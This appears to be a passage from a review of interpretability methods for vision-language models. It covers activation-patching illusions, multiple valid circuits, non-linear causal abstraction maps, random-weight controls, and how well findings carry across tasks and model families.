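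To explain why the model called this banana yellow, a researcher would need to measure how much the final logits in that run depended on the picture, the preceding words and what the model learned about bananas in training. The measurement must follow visual information through the question's words and include the MLPs as well as the attention heads. Correcting the supposed fault should then change the answer to "blue", while equally large changes elsewhere should not. The researcher should also be able to use the explanation to predict the model's answer for a slightly different picture, such as the same banana in green.

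## When a successful experiment supports the wrong explanation

Suppose a researcher copies part of an activation from LLaVA's run on a picture of a yellow shirt into its run on a picture of a white one, and the answer changes from "White" to "Yellow". The copied part can change the answer, but it may play no role when LLaVA names colours normally. Other explanations may also fit the result equally well. Most research on misreading such results uses text-only models or very small networks, but VLM researchers rely on the same methods.

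### Waking a dormant pathway

Activation patching often copies the whole output of a component, such as an attention head. Researchers can also copy only what an activation contains along one direction, given by a vector v of length 1:

h_new = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) · v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace of a model's activations can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

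A network with only two numbers in its activation, (a, d), shows how a successful experiment can support the wrong explanation. The number a is 1 for some inputs and −1 for others, but no later part of the network uses it. The output is d, which is 0 for every input. A researcher copies from a source with the state (1, 0) into a target with the state (−1, 0).

| What the researcher copies | Target's state after the patch | Output |
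|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Only a | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only d | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Along the direction (1, 1)/√2, the source has the value 1/√2 and the target −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the target. This difference comes entirely from a, which no later computation uses, but the patch also adds 1 to d, which determines the output. The patched state is (0, 1), which no ordinary input produces.

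Makelov and colleagues' own example is a network that does use its input. For an input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Copying the state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the third number, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1.

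They then found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a text-only model. Each prompt introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and broke off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model had to add the name that had appeared only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

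Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as if the two names had swapped places. They trained one direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

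| What the researchers copied | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. Most of the MLP patch's effect depended on this disconnected part. Copying the MLP's whole activation even slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects.

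The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the patch doesn't require an MLP that has learned anything about names. They also showed that such patches are closely related to weight edits such as ROME, which helps explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a correct direction can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the three-number network, both groups agree that the third number carries the input. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), since twice −0.4 plus 0.8 is zero. When Wu and colleagues removed this part, the patch from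 5 into 1 produced 1.8 instead of 5.

The 1.8 depends on not rescaling the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), to length 1. Rescaling restores the full effect, but it also does so for the illusory direction. With or without rescaling, the test fails to distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the axes would swap the directions' roles. Their argument therefore depends on real models, whose MLPs and attention heads are separate components.

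Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a component that closes almost half of the logit gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of statements. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer.

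The two groups agree more on measurements than on terminology. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching in the residual stream changed the answer in about 70% of cases, and patching in the MLP changed it in 4%. They regard an effect like the one in the MLP, if well established, as a discovery about the model's latent structure. But the whole-MLP patch is strong evidence that this MLP does not play a major role in how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence, because giving the MLP a value from another real input did not move the answer in the expected direction.

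Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and checking them with other experiments. Li, Li and colleagues trained their direction for switching VLMs between the picture and prior knowledge in the residual stream, which reduces the risk. But they then set the activation along it to a chosen constant. One could check whether ordinary runs that follow the picture already differ along that direction from those that follow prior knowledge. If they do not, the intervention may control the choice through a mechanism that the models never use.

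### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if every component in a proposed circuit is active and useful, a different circuit may explain the behaviour just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens in networks small enough that they could list all the possibilities.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. An explanation had to include the logical operations, such as AND and OR, that the network combines to compute XOR, and where in the network each one takes place.

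They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

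In the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent either algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a run on another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches that could not be extended to cover more activations, including some for each algorithm, so passing the intervention test did not identify a single algorithm.

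Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four operations did not clearly reduce it further. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

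These totals exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. The researchers acknowledge that large models trained on varied data might behave differently. But the problem grew with model size in their experiments, so someone who thinks it disappears in large models would have to show why.

A two-neuron example shows how a better experiment can sometimes identify the right explanation. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues consider a network in which neurons A and B both copy the input and the output is A OR B. If a researcher sets everything outside a proposed circuit to zero, A alone, B alone, and the two together each reproduce the network's behaviour.

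Now suppose the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result.

Choosing the simplest circuit would have given the wrong answer here, because it would have discarded the only circuit that passes. Nikankin and colleagues choose the smallest circuit that reproduces most of a VLM's behaviour, a method that could leave out backups for the same reason. In a VLM with over a thousand heads, nobody knows in advance which interventions would tell all the alternatives apart.

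Méloux and colleagues accept that a non-unique explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict or control a model. Similarly, physicists can describe the same motion with Newton's laws or with equations based on energy, and they choose whichever is more convenient.

How useful this response is depends on what people want to predict. The circuit with only A correctly predicts the network's output for every input, but an engineer who relied on it to disable the behaviour would remove A and find that nothing had changed. Researchers therefore need to say which interventions an explanation covers. When several explanations pass the same tests, they can also report all of them, for example by saying that either A or B is enough.

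### Matching a network to any algorithm

Many researchers use a framework called causal abstraction to test whether a network implements an algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, then check that changing the variable has the same effect as changing the activations. In the shapes-and-letters task, the algorithm might have a variable for the panel that contains the star. Changing that variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the VLM should change the letter in the same way.

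The variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with an alignment map φ. They swap some of the transformed numbers between two runs and then reverse the transformation:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_target) with the chosen numbers from φ(h_source))

The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In most studies, the map φ is linear. For example, it may rotate the axes so that a direction spread over many neurons becomes a single coordinate.

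However, the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map φ to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm, provided they meet five conditions.

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
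3. In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, a sufficiently complex map could recover the whole input from an activation and then compute the algorithm's variable itself. The third condition ensures that some activation always produces the required output. The match would therefore provide no information about how the network solves the task. Hewitt and Liang had raised a similar concern about probes powerful enough to learn a task themselves.

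The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the same kind of task as the GPT-2 study. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appeared. With non-linear maps, accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size, even though these models could not do the task and so did not meet the fifth condition.

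Linear maps gave more informative results. In the 410-million-parameter model, a complex non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

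Restricting the map therefore lets researchers tell a trained network from an untrained one and compare layers. But the restriction is justified only if the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, a linear map may miss a variable that the network uses.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the restriction to linear maps as plausible, because later parts of a network can easily read information that a linear map can extract. It mentions small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but no known example of a causal variable represented this way in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding stronger and recommend choosing a map case by case.

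Another safeguard is to test on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. In their main experiments, though, the maps had worked on test sentences that were not in the training data. Testing on held-out examples is therefore not enough if they closely resemble the training examples.

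*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also mislead by joining causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. But the most restricted maps, which only rotate the axes, failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

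A perfect match between the algorithm and the network also doesn't show where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the match survives rewriting the network's activations in different coordinates, as long as no information is lost. A claim about location also requires each of the algorithm's variables to have its own separate block of the network's variables.

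Gandikota and colleagues' experiments on binding and gaze heads largely avoid the problem with φ, because they copied the heads' outputs, queries or keys directly, without using a trained map. However, such experiments can miss a variable that is spread across many heads, each of which also carries other information.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models are an example of what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a dead salmon, an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper proposes a simple test for this. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculate

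p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even with 20 random networks, p can fall just below 0.05, a common threshold for statistical significance.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes of BERT, an early language model, comparing the results with those from 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

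Random layers preserve some of the information in their input. If a review contains the word "terrible", some trace of it remains after the network has multiplied the word's vector by random matrices, and a probe can learn to use that trace. The probe's score for parts of speech gives no evidence that training made the other layers better at representing this information, though they may still contain it.

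A third experiment measured how much the layers added. The researchers trained probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors at the input explained about 45% of the variation in location. When they kept those vectors but randomised the layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers improved slightly on the input, so by the last layer they were clearly better than the random ones.

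The same comparison would be useful in a VLM. Suppose a probe can read the colour of a shirt from layer 20 of LLaVA's backbone. CLIP has already encoded much of the picture, so the probe might also succeed if the backbone had random weights. Randomising the backbone but keeping CLIP and the projector would show how much the backbone's training adds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several such controls. They answer different questions.

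| Control | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Whether the finding depends on training at all |
| Randomise the layers but keep the input vectors | Whether the layers add to what the input already contains |
| Randomise one block of the network | Whether the finding depends on what that block learned |
| Rotate the activations at random | Whether the finding is specific to the original neurons |
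| Shuffle the labels or the inputs | Whether the method can fit arbitrary data |
| Use a partly trained model | When the finding appears during training |

The paper also recommends corrections when researchers test many components at once, and repeated analyses with different data, random seeds and settings. Several of these controls take little compute, even for large models, because they reuse saved activations or need only one more run.

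Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes, are statistical controls that researchers introduced one at a time. This is their reply to researchers who may treat the false findings as flaws in particular methods and wait for better ones. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

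Passing a random-network test is also a low standard. It makes it unlikely that the finding comes from the architecture or the input alone, but several incompatible explanations may still fit the finding. The test cannot be applied directly to experiments that start from a model's correct answers, because an untrained VLM rarely gives any. Comparisons with random heads or random directions in the trained model serve a similar purpose in those experiments.

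### From synthetic tasks to ordinary pictures

Strictly speaking, an explanation that passes all these tests applies only to the kinds of input the researchers used. Researchers often choose synthetic pictures because they can control every detail. In a strip of letters, for example, they can arrange for each possible explanation to predict a different letter. This is harder to do with a description of a street scene, because many descriptions are acceptable and each word depends on the words before it as well as on the picture.

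The components may also change with the task, as the gaze heads' trouble with whole words showed. Qwen3-VL-8B's way of keeping its place in a list seemed to carry over to photographs, but that doesn't show what determines which objects the model mentions, how much detail it gives or when it stops.

Researchers could change one property of the task at a time, for example by replacing letters with objects, then plain backgrounds with photographs, then one-word answers with sentences. If a prediction failed, they would know which change had caused the failure. They could also choose one set of heads in advance and use it for every task, since selecting new heads for each task would show only that each task has some heads that can control it.

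### From one model to another

Researchers have repeated some VLM experiments across model families. Krojer and colleagues tested six existing VLMs with their method, which compares visual tokens with words in captions. The table shows the average share of visual tokens they could interpret.

| VLM | Interpretable visual tokens |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
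| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

Krojer and colleagues' method did better than the logit lens and another existing method in all six models, but the share of readable tokens varied between models. They suggest that Molmo had the highest share because its backbone, OLMo, is the closest to the models they had used to develop the experiment. A researcher who had studied only Molmo would have greatly overestimated how readable visual tokens are in LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

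*TRAPSBench* (2026) studies whether VLMs decline to answer a question when a picture doesn't contain enough information. After developing the analysis on Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers repeated the behavioural tests, probing and steering on Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. They chose these models because different organisations had trained them using separate processes.

Like Qwen3-VL, both models rarely held back on their own but did so more often with a guided prompt. On questions about things hidden behind a wall, Gemma's restraint score rose from 0.046 with the standard prompt to 0.124 with the guided one. The similarity across models makes the behaviour unlikely to be a quirk of Qwen3-VL. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so showing that the models share a mechanism requires evidence from inside them.

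Other findings have carried over only in part. Steering gaze heads worked better in Qwen3-VL than in LLaVA-1.5, and Salazar and colleagues' account of a backup route also fit Qwen3-VL better. These differences do not undermine the original results, but they show that results from one model family often cannot support a claim about VLMs in general. Testing several sizes of Qwen3-VL is not enough to establish that a finding is general, because those models have similar designs and training.

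Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on models whose weights are secret, but they can use a mechanism found in an open model to predict how a closed one will behave. If an open VLM confuses two objects whenever they have the same shape, researchers can test the closed model on similar pictures. A failed prediction would be evidence against the two models working alike, while a successful one would be weaker evidence that they do, because many different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Only people with access to the closed model's activations could check whether it contains the proposed components.
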